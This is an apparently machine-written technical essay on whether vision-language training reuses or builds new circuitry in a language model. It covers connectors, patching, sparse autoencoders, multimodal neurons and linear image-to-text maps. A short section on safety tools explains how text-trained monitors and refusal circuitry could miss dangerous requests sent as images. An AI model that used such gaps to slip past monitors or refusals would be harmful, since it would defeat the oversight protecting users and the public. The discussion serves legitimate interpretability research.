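# Whether vision-language adaptation builds new circuitry inside the language model

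## How images enter a language model, and what would count as new circuitry

A vision-language model (VLM) takes images and text as input and answers in text. Developers usually build one by taking a language model already trained on a vast amount of text, attaching a second network that processes images, and training the combination until it can describe a photograph or answer questions about a chart. The language model inside a VLM, called its backbone, has processed only text before this combined training begins.

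Mechanistic interpretability tries to explain a network's behaviour by the computations inside it, and several groups in the field have studied what visual training does to the backbone. The training may change very little, because circuitry learned from text already suffices for images. It may instead alter existing circuitry or create new circuitry.

Surprisingly, a single small layer is sometimes enough to connect an image network to an unchanged language model. Krojer, Nayak and colleagues (2026) collect three possible explanations in *LATENTLENS*. A language model may be a general-purpose computing engine that can run on nearly any kind of input. Text alone may teach a model a good deal about how the world looks. Or networks trained separately on images and on text may develop similar internal structure, so that a simple map connects them. All three explanations favour existing circuitry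 over new circuitry, but Krojer and colleagues point out that none explains how the language model takes in the image. Answering that question requires examining the model's internals.

### From pixels to an answer

Suppose a user uploads a photograph of a dog on a sofa, 560 pixels wide and 420 high, and asks which animal it shows.

The photograph first goes through an image encoder, a network that has usually been trained separately on pictures beforehand. The encoder cuts the photograph into small squares called patches and turns each patch into a vector, a list of numbers that summarises it. Shapourian, Hejazi and colleagues (2026), in *ZAYA1-VL-8B Technical Report*, describe a model with patches 14 pixels on a side, which would turn this photograph into 40 × 30 = 1,200 vectors.

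The backbone cannot use those vectors directly because its own vectors have a different length and layout. The connector (also called a projector or adapter) converts them. The simplest connector is a single matrix, as in LLaVA, whose design many later models follow. In *Visual Instruction Tuning*, Liu, Li and colleagues (2023) write this step as $H = W \cdot Z$, where $Z$ is the encoder's output, $W$ is a matrix adjusted during training, and $H$ is a sequence of visual tokens. Many later models replace the matrix with a small network. ZAYA1-VL's connector also merges each two-by-two block of patches, which would leave 300 visual tokens for the dog.

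The backbone splits the question into text tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and looks up a vector for each in a fixed table. A visual token is a vector of the same length and goes into the same sequence. *A failure of Imagination* (2026) describes the patch vectors in Qwen2.5-VL as sitting in the context like the vector of any other token. But a visual token is computed rather than looked up in the table, so it can be a vector that no text token has.

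The remaining steps are ordinary language modelling. The sequence passes through the backbone's layers, and at each layer information from the visual tokens can pass to the question's tokens, which come after them. After the last layer, the backbone outputs probabilities for the next word. If the model has identified the image correctly, "dog" should have the highest probability.

This design reserves no part of the backbone for images. Shapourian and colleagues note that most VLMs process image and text tokens with the same weights (the numbers adjusted during training). But ZAYA1-VL itself adds small adapters that are active only for visual tokens, and other models add attention layers that pass image information to the text tokens. Developers of "native" multimodal models introduce images early in the language model's training, so there is no finished text-only backbone to compare these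 models with, and no clear answer to what visual training added.

### Which weights training changes

Developers usually train a vision-language model in two stages. In the first, they train only the connector and keep the weights of the encoder and the backbone fixed, or "frozen". Liu and colleagues did this on 595,000 captioned images, and likened the result to an image tokenizer that suits the frozen language model. In the second stage, called visual instruction tuning, developers train the backbone too. For their chatbot, Liu and colleagues trained the connector and the backbone on 158,000 examples of questions, descriptions and reasoning about images, and kept the encoder frozen. *Visual Instruction Tuning Aligns Modalities through Abstraction* (Palacios, Basile and colleagues, 2026) describes the same two stages in current models, except that some developers also train the encoder in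 the second.

Both stages pursue one objective, to raise the probability of the right answer given the image and the question:

$$p(\text{answer} \mid \text{image}, \text{question}) = \prod_i p(x_i \mid \text{image}, \text{question}, x_{<i})$$

Here $x_i$ is the $i$-th token of the answer and $x_{<i}$ is the answer's tokens before it. The formula scores how well the backbone predicts the correct words, regardless of how it computes them. Old and new circuitry that give the same answers therefore score the same, so we have to inspect the model to tell which one it uses after training.

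The amount of training varies enormously between models. *Qwen3-VL Technical Report* (Qwen Team, 2025) describes training the connector alone on about 67 billion tokens, then all weights on about a trillion, then on another trillion with longer inputs and a further 100 billion with very long ones. A finding that LLaVA's backbone barely changed would be weak evidence about a model trained this much. The Qwen data also included plain text to preserve the model's language ability, so a difference between the Qwen3 backbone and the finished VLM need not come from images.

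### Parts and instruments

The backbone carries a running vector, called the residual stream, at each token's position. Every layer computes something from this vector and adds the result back to it. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) compares the residual stream to a communication channel that does no processing of its own.

Attention heads move information between positions. A head acting at the last word of the question might copy information from the patch with the dog's face into the residual stream at that word. Elhage and colleagues show that which positions a head attends to is separable from what it copies, so training could redirect a head's attention without changing what it copies. The MLP layers alternate with the attention layers, and their neurons work within one position. Each neuron responds to some pattern in the residual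 stream and adds a vector to it.

A circuit is a small set of heads and neurons that together account for most of a model's performance on a task. But many heads and neurons have several unrelated roles, a problem that *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Batson and colleagues, 2025) reviews at length. This makes them awkward units, so many researchers look for features instead. A feature is a direction in the model's internal vectors that stands for one recognisable thing, such as dogs or the French language. A network can apparently hold more features than its vectors have dimensions.

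The standard tool for finding features is the sparse autoencoder (SAE), a small network trained on saved internal vectors. It converts a vector $x$ into a long list of feature strengths, $f = \mathrm{ReLU}(W_{enc}x + b_{enc})$, where ReLU sets negative numbers to zero. It then rebuilds the vector as $\hat{x} = W_{dec}f + b_{dec}$. Training penalises both the rebuilding error and the sum of the strengths, so that few features are active at once. Each column of $W_{dec}$ is one feature's direction.

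SAEs can reconstruct a model's activations poorly. Sharkey and colleagues cite an SAE with 16 million features that, when inserted into GPT-4, cut its performance to that of a model trained with a tenth of the compute. They also warn that the features an SAE learns depend on its training data. A feature that appears only after an SAE is trained on visual tokens may therefore have been in the model before it was adapted to images.

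SAEs describe what is present, but to learn what a component does, researchers intervene on it. In ablation, they switch a component off and measure what the model can no longer do. The review *Mechanistic Interpretability for AI Safety* (2024) lists several ways to do this, which replace the component's value with zero, its average, a random value or a value taken from another input.

*How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024) defines patching as overwriting internal values in one run with values saved from another. In an example from *PatchLens* (2026), a model completes "The Eiffel Tower is in" with "Paris" and "The Colosseum is in" with "Rome". The experimenter reruns the Colosseum prompt but replaces the value at one layer and one position with the value from the Eiffel Tower run. If the answer moves towards "Paris", that value was enough to carry the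 difference. In a VLM, the two runs might use two photographs, or a photograph and its caption.

Patching and ablation can both mislead. *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP* (Lamsiyah, Danilov and colleagues, 2026) describes a case in which a patch changed the answer through a route that the model does not normally use. Patching could likewise make a text backbone appear to have an image mechanism that it never uses. Ablation can instead miss a component that the model does use, if another component does the same work in parallel.

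Kadu, Kalyanasundaram and Krishnan (2026) point out in *What Can Activation Patching Actually Establish?* that patching one site at a time generally cannot show whether a head's effect would stay the same if an earlier head changed. This matters here because visual instruction tuning can change every earlier head at once. The problem may often be small. On one well-studied pair of heads in the language model GPT-2 small, they found that altering the earlier head shifted the later one's effect by a median of only 2.62 per cent of its typical size. Even so, a measurement on the backbone cannot replace the same measurement on the VLM.

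### Reuse, repurposing and construction

With these instruments, the three possible outcomes of visual training can have definitions that an experiment could decide between.

| Outcome | What it means | What one would observe |
|---|---|---|
| Reuse | An existing component does its old job on image input | The component has the same role on text in the backbone as on images in the VLM, and ablating it harms both |
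| Repurposing | Training changes what an existing component detects or writes | The component has a measurable role in both models, and the roles differ |
| Construction | Training creates a mechanism that the backbone did not have | The VLM depends on the mechanism, and a serious search of the backbone, with images as well as text, fails to find it |

Papers use these words loosely. For instance, Palacios and colleagues use "repurposing" to describe image information entering layers that already form abstract representations of text, which is closer to reuse as the table defines it.

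Whether a head counts as reused or repurposed also depends on how its original job is described. Suppose that, on text, a head attends from a question to the noun it concerns and copies information about that noun. In the VLM, when the question is about a dog in the image, the same head attends to the patches that show the dog. This is reuse if the original job was "find the thing in question and fetch its properties," but repurposing if it was "attend to nouns." Both descriptions fit the head's behavior on text. To support either claim, a description should also predict the head's behavior on inputs that weren't used to write it.

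Visual instruction tuning normally adds no heads or neurons to the backbone, so any new circuitry has to come from changes to existing components. A head's weights may come to do something unrelated to what they did before, or existing components may be combined in a new way. The distinction between old and new can be fine, as an example from text shows. *Patches of Nonlinearity* (Bigoulaeva, Rohweder and colleagues, 2026) found that a language model without instruction tuning already forms compact internal summaries of an instruction, but that these summaries select the circuit for the task in later layers only after instruction tuning.

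The most detailed example here of how to test such claims is also text-only. In *Fine-Tuning Enhances Existing Mechanisms*, Prakash, Rott Shaham and colleagues (2024) studied how models track which object is in which box. In LLaMA-7B they found a circuit of 72 attention heads that matched the full model's accuracy of 0.66 with all other heads ablated. They then tested the same heads in three fine-tuned versions of the model. In one tuned on conversations, the circuit reached 0.65, compared with 0.67 for the full model. In two tuned on arithmetic, it reached 0.73 and 0.72, compared with 0.82 for the full models, while random sets of heads scored close to zero.

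The original circuit remained, but in the arithmetic models it no longer fully accounted for their performance. A new search in those models found circuits of 175 heads that roughly contained the original 72. Prakash and colleagues also found that the heads pass along the object's position in both the original and the tuned models. When they patched values from the tuned models into LLaMA-7B, its performance improved, which would be hard to explain if the models stored the information in different forms. The head count doesn't show whether the hundred or so extra heads were reused, repurposed or part of something new.

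Fine-tuning on text seems, more often than not, to strengthen or redirect abilities the model already has, judging by the studies that *Many Biases, One Circuit* (2026) collects. Images might be different because they are a new kind of input, not just a new task.

### Overlap is not preservation

Two easily confused measurements bear on this question. Cross-modal overlap is how much one model uses the same components for images and text, while preservation is how much a component in the finished VLM keeps the role it had in the text-only backbone.

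In an invented example, a VLM's backbone has 1,000 attention heads. Answering a question about a picture takes 50 of them, and answering the same question about a written description also takes 50. The two sets share 10 heads. Chance alone would give an average of 2.5 (50 × 50 / 1,000), so the overlap is above chance, but it is still low, since four fifths of the picture heads play no part in the text task. This low overlap does not by itself show that visual training built a separate circuit for pictures.

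Now suppose that all 50 of those picture heads already did the same job on some kind of text in the backbone before visual training. Perhaps 20 of them compared quantities and 30 gathered scattered mentions of one object. Preservation is then complete. The picture task uses different heads from the text task because it calls for different operations, so the two circuits are distinct even though neither is new. For example, a written description may state that the cup is left of the plate, whereas with a picture the model has to work that out from where the patches are.

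Conversely, a VLM could use the same 50 heads for both tasks even though training had changed what all 50 of them do. Anyone who had only the finished VLM would see an overlap of 100 per cent and might well infer reuse.

Showing preservation therefore requires the original backbone and a way to match its parts with the VLM's. Matching heads is fairly easy when the architecture stays the same. *Tracing mechanisms of sycophantic agreement in language models* (2026) compares Llama-3.1-8B with its instruction-tuned version head by head, since the same layer and head numbers refer to corresponding heads in both. A VLM and its backbone can usually be matched the same way. Features are harder to match because they depend on the SAE. In *Towards Understanding Multimodal Fine-Tuning*, Naghashyar, Batra and colleagues (2026) start with an SAE made for the text backbone, continue training it on the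 VLM, and measure the angle between each feature's old and new directions. A small angle suggests the feature was preserved, while a large one suggests it was repurposed, though retraining the SAE might also have caused the change.

A text-only backbone cannot take in an image, so we cannot directly measure how its attention heads handled images before adaptation. The first training stage offers a way around this.

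### What a frozen backbone can and cannot show

When developers train only the connector, the backbone's weights do not change. Any mechanism the backbone applies to images was therefore available before training, so the training neither built new circuitry inside the backbone nor repurposed existing circuitry by changing its weights.

However, a computation can be available in the backbone without being in use on text. Training optimizes the connector to produce vectors that make the backbone give the right answer, and those vectors can be unlike any word's. They could trigger computations that ordinary text never does, much as an activation patch can act through a pathway that is normally inactive. Showing full reuse would also require finding that the same attention heads do the same job on text.

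The encoder may already have recognised the dog, leaving the backbone only to name it. Many VLMs use CLIP, an encoder trained to match pictures to captions, so its output may be partly aligned with language before it reaches the connector. An encoder without such training allows a stricter test of what the backbone does, and so does a connector that is a single matrix, since one matrix can do little processing.

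A frozen backbone's failure at a visual task is weaker evidence than its success, because failure has several possible causes. The backbone may lack a mechanism, but the connector may equally have been too small or too briefly trained, or the encoder may have discarded detail that the task needs. Even success does not show what happens once the backbone is trained, because training could replace an adequate old mechanism with a better new one. A more informative comparison runs the same images through the same VLM after the connector stage and again after visual instruction tuning, and checks which heads and features the answers depend on each time.

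### Why the answer matters for safety tools

Sharkey and colleagues' goals for interpretability include monitoring AI systems for signs of dangerous reasoning and changing the internal mechanisms that produce it. Researchers have built most of the tools for this on text. Suppose a monitor tracks one direction in the residual stream that represents requests about weapons. If images reuse that direction, the monitor should work about as well on a photographed request as on a typed one. If training has repurposed the direction, the monitor will raise false alarms or miss real requests. If images use a separate mechanism, the monitor may not detect photographed requests at all.

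The early evidence is mixed. Naghashyar and colleagues found that SAEs built from a text dictionary fit visual tokens less closely than text tokens. Krojer and colleagues found that a popular text-based method for labelling internal vectors makes visual tokens look far less interpretable than they are, though their better replacement also relies on text. When a tool fails on images, the cause may be a flaw in the tool rather than new circuitry.

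Safeguards can fail even when the circuitry behind them is preserved. A backbone could keep every head that leads it to refuse a dangerous written request, with each head's role unchanged, and the VLM could still comply when the same request arrives as a picture, because the visual tokens never activate those heads.

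## A frozen language model given images through one linear layer

Tsimpoukelli, Menick and colleagues (2021), in *Multimodal Few-Shot Learning with Frozen Language Models*, gave images to a language model of 7 billion parameters without changing any of its weights. The language model in their system, Frozen, had been trained only on web text, and the image encoder started from random weights. A linear layer turned the encoder's output into two vectors, each the length of a word's vector, which went into the sequence before the caption. During training on about three million captioned images, the error in the predicted caption passed back through the frozen language model to the encoder, adjusting the encoder's weights until the two vectors led the language model to write something close to the right caption.

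Frozen was trained only to caption images, but it could also answer some questions about them. On VQAv2, a standard benchmark for this task, it got 29.5 per cent right, and 38.2 per cent when the prompt included four worked examples. Much of that accuracy came from guessing based on the wording of the questions. A control version trained on blacked-out images scored 26.2 and 33.3 per cent, so the images added only three to five points.

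Training the backbone as well lowered the scores to 24.0 and 29.2 per cent. Tsimpoukelli and colleagues attributed this to the small number of captioned images compared with the amount of text the backbone had learned from. A system trained from scratch on the three million captions alone scored zero, so pretraining on text had evidently supplied something that the captions could not.

Frozen relied partly on knowledge the language model already had. Its training captions had general words in place of proper names, yet when shown an aeroplane and asked who invented it, Frozen could answer with the Wright brothers. To a limited extent, it could also learn new names from a prompt containing pictures labelled with nonsense words such as "dax" and "blicket", followed by a new picture to name. With five different examples of each of two categories, it was right 58.9 per cent of the time, against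 45.3 per cent for a version without access to the pictures. With five categories, it was not reliably better than chance.

These scores are modest, but the backbone had learned only from text, so it could already link a new word to something other than a word. It is less clear how much the encoder had first converted the images into a word-like form. Because the encoder was trained through the backbone, it may have learned to output something close to the names of objects.

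### One matrix between two finished networks

Merullo, Castricato and colleagues (2022), in *Linearly Mapping from Image to Text Space*, largely removed that possibility by freezing the encoder too. Their method, LiMBeR, connects an already trained image encoder to an already trained language model, the 6-billion-parameter GPT-J, by training a single matrix between them on captioned images. For one encoder, the matrix converts vectors of length 1,024 into vectors of length 4,096. It has about 4.2 million parameters, less than a thousandth as many as GPT-J, so it can do little of the image recognition itself.

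The image encoders differed in how much language their training included. CLIP learned from whole captions. An NF-ResNet50 learned to sort ImageNet pictures into named classes, so its training included linguistic categories but no sentences. BEIT learned only to fill in hidden parts of pictures, without labels. The captioning scores below are for COCO and NoCaps, two sets of captioned photographs. They use CIDEr-D, which rewards a caption for using the informative words that people used for the same image. The last column comes from a separate test on photographs of 50 kinds of animal, in which a caption counted as correct if it named the animal.

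| Encoder | Language in its training | NoCaps | COCO | Animals named |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NF-ResNet50, random weights | None | 5.0 | 4.8 | 0.4% |
| BEIT | None | 18.9 | 22.3 | 13% |
| NF-ResNet50 | Class labels | 28.5 | 36.2 | 43% |
| BEIT, further trained to classify | Class labels | 45.3 | 51.0 | not given |
| CLIP | Full captions | 43.9 | 54.9 | 59% |

Captions were better with encoders that had been exposed to more language in training. The ranking of the three encoders is only suggestive, though, because they differ in other ways, including the number of visual tokens they supplied per image (two for NF-ResNet50, 144 for CLIP and 196 for BEIT). The two BEIT rows are a better comparison because they show the same network before and after training on class labels. That training more than doubled its captioning scores.

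Plain BEIT is the most relevant encoder to the question of old and new circuitry, because it had been trained without text and GPT-J without images. GPT-J's captions for BEIT's images were vague, but far better than its captions for images from an untrained encoder. When it named the wrong animal, it usually named a similar one. On average, the real animal and the one GPT-J most often confused with it shared 62 per cent of their listed properties, such as stripes or claws, compared with 68 per cent for NF-ResNet50 and 59 per cent for CLIP. Much of the missing detail was probably absent from BEIT's outputs, since simple classifiers that Merullo and colleagues trained directly on the encoders' outputs also had more trouble with fine categories when using BEIT's.

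GPT-J did less well at answering questions about images than at captioning them. With four worked examples, it scored 37.0 per cent on VQAv2 without images, 31.7 per cent with images encoded by BEIT, and only 40.3 per cent with images encoded by CLIP. Vague information about an image can be enough for a passable caption but can make answers to detailed questions less accurate than they would be without the image.

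Training more of the system helped little. MAGMA, another model built from CLIP and GPT-J, also trains the image encoder and adds small trained adapters to the language model. Merullo and colleagues trained their own version, which scored 47.5 on COCO captions, below the 54.9 of the linear layer alone, and 41.5 per cent on the questions, slightly above the linear layer's score. The language model seems to need no new circuitry, at least for short captions.

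### Tracing a caption to single neurons

LiMBeR showed that GPT-J can turn BEIT's vectors into words, but not where in the network this happens. Schwettmann, Chowdhury and colleagues (2023) looked for the location in *Multimodal Neurons in Pretrained Text-Only Transformers*. They compare the BEIT version of LiMBeR to William Molyneux's 1688 question to John Locke about whether a blind person who gained sight would recognise by eye the objects they knew by touch. The comparison slightly overstates the model's achievement, since the matrix had already been trained on millions of captioned images.

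They examined the neurons in GPT-J's MLP layers, of which there are 16,384 in each of 28 layers. The model first captions an image, and the experimenters take the first noun in the caption, say "horse". Before choosing a word, the model gives every word in its vocabulary a raw score, called a logit. Each neuron then gets an attribution score for the noun:

$$g_{k,c} = Z^k_p \, \frac{\partial y^c}{\partial Z^k_p}$$

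Here $Z^k_p$ is the value of neuron $k$ at image patch $p$, before the activation function, and $y^c$ is the logit of word $c$. The derivative is the rate at which the logit changes when the neuron's value changes slightly. The product of the derivative and the value estimates how much the logit would fall if the value dropped to zero. For example, if a neuron had a value of 2 and a derivative of 0.01, its score would be 0.02, so setting its value to zero should lower the logit by about 0.02.

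The estimate assumes that the slope stays constant down to zero, which it generally does not, and Schwettmann and colleagues call it a rough heuristic. But it takes far less compute than ablating neurons one at a time, because a single backward pass scores all of the roughly 459,000 neurons, while ablation would need a separate run for each. For the sample images in their supplement, the highest scores lie between about 0.004 and 0.02. No single neuron contributes much, so a caption has to depend on many of them at once.

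A high score means that a neuron matters for the word. To find out what the neuron contributes, Schwettmann and colleagues used its output weights. An active neuron adds a fixed vector, scaled by its activation, to the residual stream. At the end of the network, GPT-J multiplies the residual stream by a matrix $W_d$, which has a row for every token in the vocabulary, to produce the logits. Multiplying $W_d$ by the neuron's fixed vector therefore shows which words the neuron promotes. For neuron 2019 in layer 14, these include "horses", "racing", "ponies" and "ridden", and they describe it as a horse detector.

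This way of interpreting a neuron skips the layers between it and the output, so it works only if those layers leave the neuron's vector mostly unchanged. It also skips the movement of information between positions. The neuron adds its vector at the position of an image patch, but the model generates the caption at the end of the sequence, so attention heads have to carry the information there. The study did not trace those heads.

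To check whether the neurons respond to the right part of an image, the researchers marked the patches where each neuron was most active and compared them with hand-drawn outlines of objects. In one sample image, the overlap with the outline, measured as intersection over union, was 36 per cent for neuron 2019 and 68 per cent for the average of all the top neurons. Across 12 object categories, the top neurons matched the outlines better than random neurons from the same layers did.

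### What the neurons do to the caption

Most of the top-scoring neurons lie in layers 5 to 10, so the horse neuron is a late one. Half of the top-scoring neurons counted as interpretable, but the criterion was loose. At least seven of a neuron's ten top tokens had to be English dictionary words of three letters or more, and the words did not have to suit the image. Other neurons decode to punctuation or to fragments such as "onds" and "rog". Neuron 927 in layer 10, which decodes to both of those fragments, ranks in the top 20 for three of the sample images in the supplement, so it may have a general role in captioning that its top tokens don't show.

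The decoded words match the images on average. Schwettmann and colleagues measured this with CLIPScore, which uses CLIP to score how well a text matches a picture. For each image, they took the neuron whose word list scored best. These lists averaged 23.4, close to the 23.6 for the model's own captions, while word lists paired with the wrong images averaged 21.7.

Ablation gives better evidence because it tests whether the neurons cause the caption. The experimenters switched off neurons in order of attribution score, up to 6,400 of them, or about 1.4 per cent of the total. The probability of the original noun fell by 80 per cent on average. Switching off 6,400 random neurons from the same layers barely affected it. Captions often changed to describe something related. "A dog with a cat" became "a lion and a zebra" after 100 ablations and "a tiger" after 3,200, and a caption about a man surfing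 on a wave changed to one about a man in a kayak on a lake after 50.

Random neurons are a weak baseline, though, because the attribution score already estimates how ablation will affect this noun in this image. Neurons with high scores should therefore beat randomly chosen ones. A stricter control would ablate the top neurons for "bicycle" and check whether the model can still produce "horse". Without that control, the 80 per cent could come partly from neurons the model needs for any caption.

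Schwettmann and colleagues tested whether the linear layer already turns image patches into the right words. For each visual token, they listed the five text tokens with the most similar vectors. One patch from a photograph of a snowboarder gave "nav", "GY", "+++", "done" and "Sets". Over 1,000 images, such lists had an average CLIPScore of 19.17, against 19.22 for random vectors and 27.89 for nouns from human captions. They conclude that the translation into language happens inside GPT-J. But LatentLens, a newer method, finds meaning in visual tokens that this comparison misses, so the result safely shows only that the visual tokens are not close to the vectors of fitting words.

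### Did anything emerge?

On their project page, Schwettmann and colleagues write that "the emergence of multimodal neurons" does not require joint training on images and language. The neurons emerged only in the sense that the researchers found them by giving GPT-J images. Nothing new formed inside the model, and all the weights of neuron 2019 came from training on text.

Whether this is reuse depends on what the neuron does on text. Its output weights show which words it promotes when it is active, but not what activates it there. The obvious guess is that it responds to passages about horses, and there is good reason to believe something close to this. Training adjusts a neuron's output weights only when the neuron is active, so this one must have been active on many texts where "horses" or "ponies" was a likely next word.

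But predicting a horse-related word differs somewhat from detecting a horse. On text, the neuron might be active just before such a word and inactive just after it, whereas on images it is active at the patches where the horse appears.

An experiment on text alone could settle much of this. It would record when neuron 2019 is active as GPT-J processes sentences about horses and about other things, then ablate the neuron and test whether horse words become less likely. Every input in Schwettmann and colleagues' experiments contained an image, so they did not test this, though later work sometimes reads as though they had. *Learning to See Before Seeing* (Han, Tong and colleagues, 2025) cites them, among others, for neurons that respond to the same concept in both text and images. The horse neuron may well do so, but there is direct evidence only for its response to images.

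### Other methods find other neurons

Pan, Cao and colleagues (2023), in *Finding and Editing Multi-Modal Neurons in Pre-Trained Transformer*, searched two finished VLMs, LLaVA and InstructBLIP, with a simpler score. The score is a neuron's activation at the last position before the noun, multiplied by how strongly the neuron's output weights promote that noun. It needs no gradients, but it counts only the neuron's direct effect on the output, not its effect through later layers. The top-scoring neurons were mostly in the higher layers.

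For a photograph of a church, one of LLaVA's top neurons by this score decodes to "church", "churches" and the German "Kirche". The decoded words generally fitted the noun better than those of neurons picked by the attribution score, partly because a neuron can hardly score well here unless its output weights promote the noun. The recurrence of the same neurons across images is more impressive. When Pan and colleagues used five different images of the same thing, the share of the top 100 neurons common to all five was over 20 per cent in LLaVA and mostly over 40 per cent in InstructBLIP. For the attribution score, the shares were mainly under 10 per cent in LLaVA and under 30 per cent in InstructBLIP.

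Pan and colleagues also edited the output weights of one noun's neurons so that they promoted a different noun. InstructBLIP described a white cat sleeping in a tree before the edit and "a white clock sleeping in a tree" afterwards. Because the caption still described the clock as sleeping, the edit seems to have replaced the word without changing the rest of the model's information about the scene. These neurons probably belong to a late stage, where the model selects a word. LLaVA's developers had trained its backbone on images, so the study cannot establish what that model's neurons did before that training. The study's main experiments also started from images.

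Sato and Takagi (2025), in *Identifying Multi-modal Knowledge Neurons in Pretrained Transformers via Two-stage Filtering*, digitally removed one object, such as a bear, from a photograph and kept the neurons whose activation at the image's positions dropped. From these they selected the neurons with a high product of activation and gradient, a measure much like the attribution score above. They then compared all three methods on MiniGPT-4 by adding noise to the neurons each method had picked. They measured suppression, the share of cases in which the target object vanished from the caption, and retention, the share in which other objects in other images stayed in their captions.

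| How the method picks neurons | Where they lie | Suppression | Retention |
|---|---|---|---|
| Activation times gradient | Earlier layers | 0.746 | 0.374 |
| Direct promotion of the noun | Final layer | 0.372 | 0.735 |
| Object removal, then activation times gradient | Middle to later layers | 0.771 | 0.696 |

The first row comes close to the stricter control that the ablation experiment lacked. Adding noise to the neurons for one object usually removed other objects from the caption as well, and for the bear it reduced the caption to a long string of Rs. Many of the neurons with high attribution scores therefore appear to contribute to captioning in general.

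The comparison also has weaknesses. The noise had a standard deviation of at least 40, while the drops in activation that qualified a neuron for selection were around 1 or 2. Noise that large pushes a model far from anything it normally computes. Sato and Takagi also averaged the two earlier methods' scores over the image's positions. Pan and colleagues had designed their method for the last position, so the averaging may explain its weak suppression. Sato and Takagi used 90 images in all and set the selection thresholds by hand.

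Even so, three reasonable methods locate the neurons in three different parts of the same network. The methods may detect different stages of one process, from early neurons that respond to what a patch contains to late ones that make a particular word more likely. The finding that most multimodal neurons lie in layers 5 to 10 holds for GPT-J under one definition of importance, and it is not a reliable guide to where a VLM recognises things.

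### Whether the connector does the recognising

The small connector networks in many later VLMs might do some of the recognising themselves. Verma, Choi and colleagues (2024), in *Cross-Modal Projection in Multimodal LLMs Doesn't Really Project Visual Attributes*, tested this on LLaVA-1.5, whose connector is a two-layer network with about 20 million parameters. They fine-tuned the model on four specialised tasks, including identifying leaf diseases and skin diseases. They trained only the connector in one version and both the connector and the backbone in another. They then trained a separate classifier on the connector's outputs to measure how well the right answer could be predicted from them.

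On leaf diseases, training only the connector raised the model's score from 0.11 to 0.22 on a scale from 0 to 1, while the separate classifier's score fell from 0.57 to 0.41. When the backbone was trained too, the model reached 0.60 and the classifier 0.53. In all four tasks, the model improved while the connector's outputs became less informative. Verma and colleagues conclude that it is the language model's parameters that model visual attributes, even when those parameters are frozen.

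The classifier's starting score of 0.57 suggests a more modest interpretation, because it shows that the connector's outputs already contained a good deal of information about leaf diseases before any fine-tuning. The model made almost no use of it. Training the connector seems to have discarded some of this information and made more of the rest usable by the frozen backbone. The prompt also listed the possible diseases, so the backbone only had to match a pattern to one of the names. The result is still evidence for existing machinery, because no weight in the backbone changed. But LLaVA-1.5 had already been through visual instruction tuning, and the machinery could have formed then instead of during text-only training.

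### Why a single matrix is enough

Merullo and colleagues took LiMBeR's success as a sign that vision models and language models organise concepts in similar ways. *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Huh, Cheung and colleagues, 2024) cites this result to support the broader claim that networks trained on different kinds of data are converging on a shared statistical model of reality.

Their own evidence comes from Wikipedia pictures and their captions. For each picture, they find the $k$ other pictures to which a vision model gives the most similar vectors. For its caption, they find the $k$ other captions to which a language model gives the most similar vectors. The alignment of the two models is the average overlap between these sets of neighbours:

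$$m = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \frac{|N_{\text{image}}(i) \cap N_{\text{text}}(i)|}{k}$$

If both models put the horse next to the zebra and the donkey, the overlap for the horse is high. Huh and colleagues found that the better a language model was at predicting text, the more it overlapped with vision models, although none of the language models had been trained on images. CLIP models, which had been trained with captions, overlapped with the language models more than other vision models did. In LiMBeR, too, training an image encoder with language made it easier to connect to the language model.

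Some of the evidence for convergence has since weakened. Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026), in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, point out that larger models have longer vectors and more layers, and that common similarity measures rise with both, even for models that have nothing in common. Longer vectors leave more room for chance agreement, and more layers mean more pairs to compare, of which researchers usually report the best. To correct for this, Gröger and colleagues shuffled the captions so that each went with the wrong picture, recomputed the similarity many times, and counted only similarity above what the shuffled data produced.

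Across 204 pairs of models, the correction greatly weakened the results from measures of overall similarity. The correlation between one popular measure, linear CKA, and the language models' ability fell from 0.86 to 0.45. The correlation for the nearest-neighbour measure stayed at about 0.85. The correction had little effect on this measure because, with 10 neighbours among 1,024 pictures, chance gives an overlap of about 1 per cent. Gröger and colleagues conclude that models' representations converge on which things are close to each other, but not on how far apart things are.

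A single matrix can turn one space into another if the two have the same overall shape. Sharing only neighbourhoods is not enough, because one space could be a nonlinear distortion of the other that keeps every neighbour in place, and no single matrix could undo that. The similarity scores also come from the best-matching pair of layers, whereas LiMBeR's matrix feeds GPT-J's first layer, where visual tokens are far from words that fit the image. Similar structure might explain why a picture of a horse can end up, several layers in, where a text about horses would, but GPT-J's early layers still have to bring it there, and how they do so is unknown.

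Another proposal is that text alone teaches a model a lot about the visual world. Han and colleagues trained more than 100 language models on different mixtures of text, turned each into a VLM and tested it on questions about images. Raising the share of reasoning-heavy text, such as code and mathematics, improved the VLMs until that share reached about three quarters. A small amount of text describing how things look also helped, but adding more made little difference. The benefit of reasoning-heavy text on reasoning tasks was nearly the same with three different image encoders, while results on perception tasks varied with the encoder and depended more on the visual instruction tuning data. The mixture had a modest effect on performance, with average scores ranging from 30.7 to 32.7 per cent in one search over 24 mixtures.

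This division of labour fits LiMBeR, where the choice of encoder largely determined whether GPT-J could name the animal. But the results from Han and colleagues are only indirect evidence about linear maps, because their connector was a small network and they trained the backbone on images. Text about mathematics may have helped their models learn from images faster without preparing them to use images before that training. A more direct test would be to freeze each of these language models, train only a matrix, and check whether the mathematics still helped.

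## Reading visual tokens as words and text features

In the 2023 neuron study, the visual tokens entering GPT-J were no closer to words describing the image than random vectors were, yet the captions named what was in the picture. Several groups have since compared visual tokens at every layer of the language model with vectors whose meaning in text is known. If a patch showing a dog comes to resemble the model's representation of the word "dog", later layers might treat it as they treat the word, but most of the evidence measures only the resemblance and not how the model uses the patch.

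### Three lenses

Each method, or "lens", takes the residual stream vector $h$ at one visual token and one layer, scores it against labelled reference vectors, and returns the labels of the highest-scoring ones. The lenses differ in where the reference vectors come from.

The embedding lens compares a visual token's vector with the vectors in the table where the backbone looks up its input words. It ranks the words by cosine similarity, which measures how closely two vectors point in the same direction, regardless of their lengths. The 2023 result came from this kind of comparison.

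The logit lens uses the other end of the network. It takes the output matrix, here called $W_U$, which normally scores the possible next tokens after the last layer, and applies it at an earlier layer, as though the model had to answer at once:

$$p(w \mid h) = \mathrm{softmax}(W_U h)_w$$

Softmax turns the scores into probabilities. Because the matrix is used to predict the next token, the logit lens can show what might follow a word instead of the word itself. In an example from Krojer and colleagues, it returned "potato" for a patch containing the printed word "couch".

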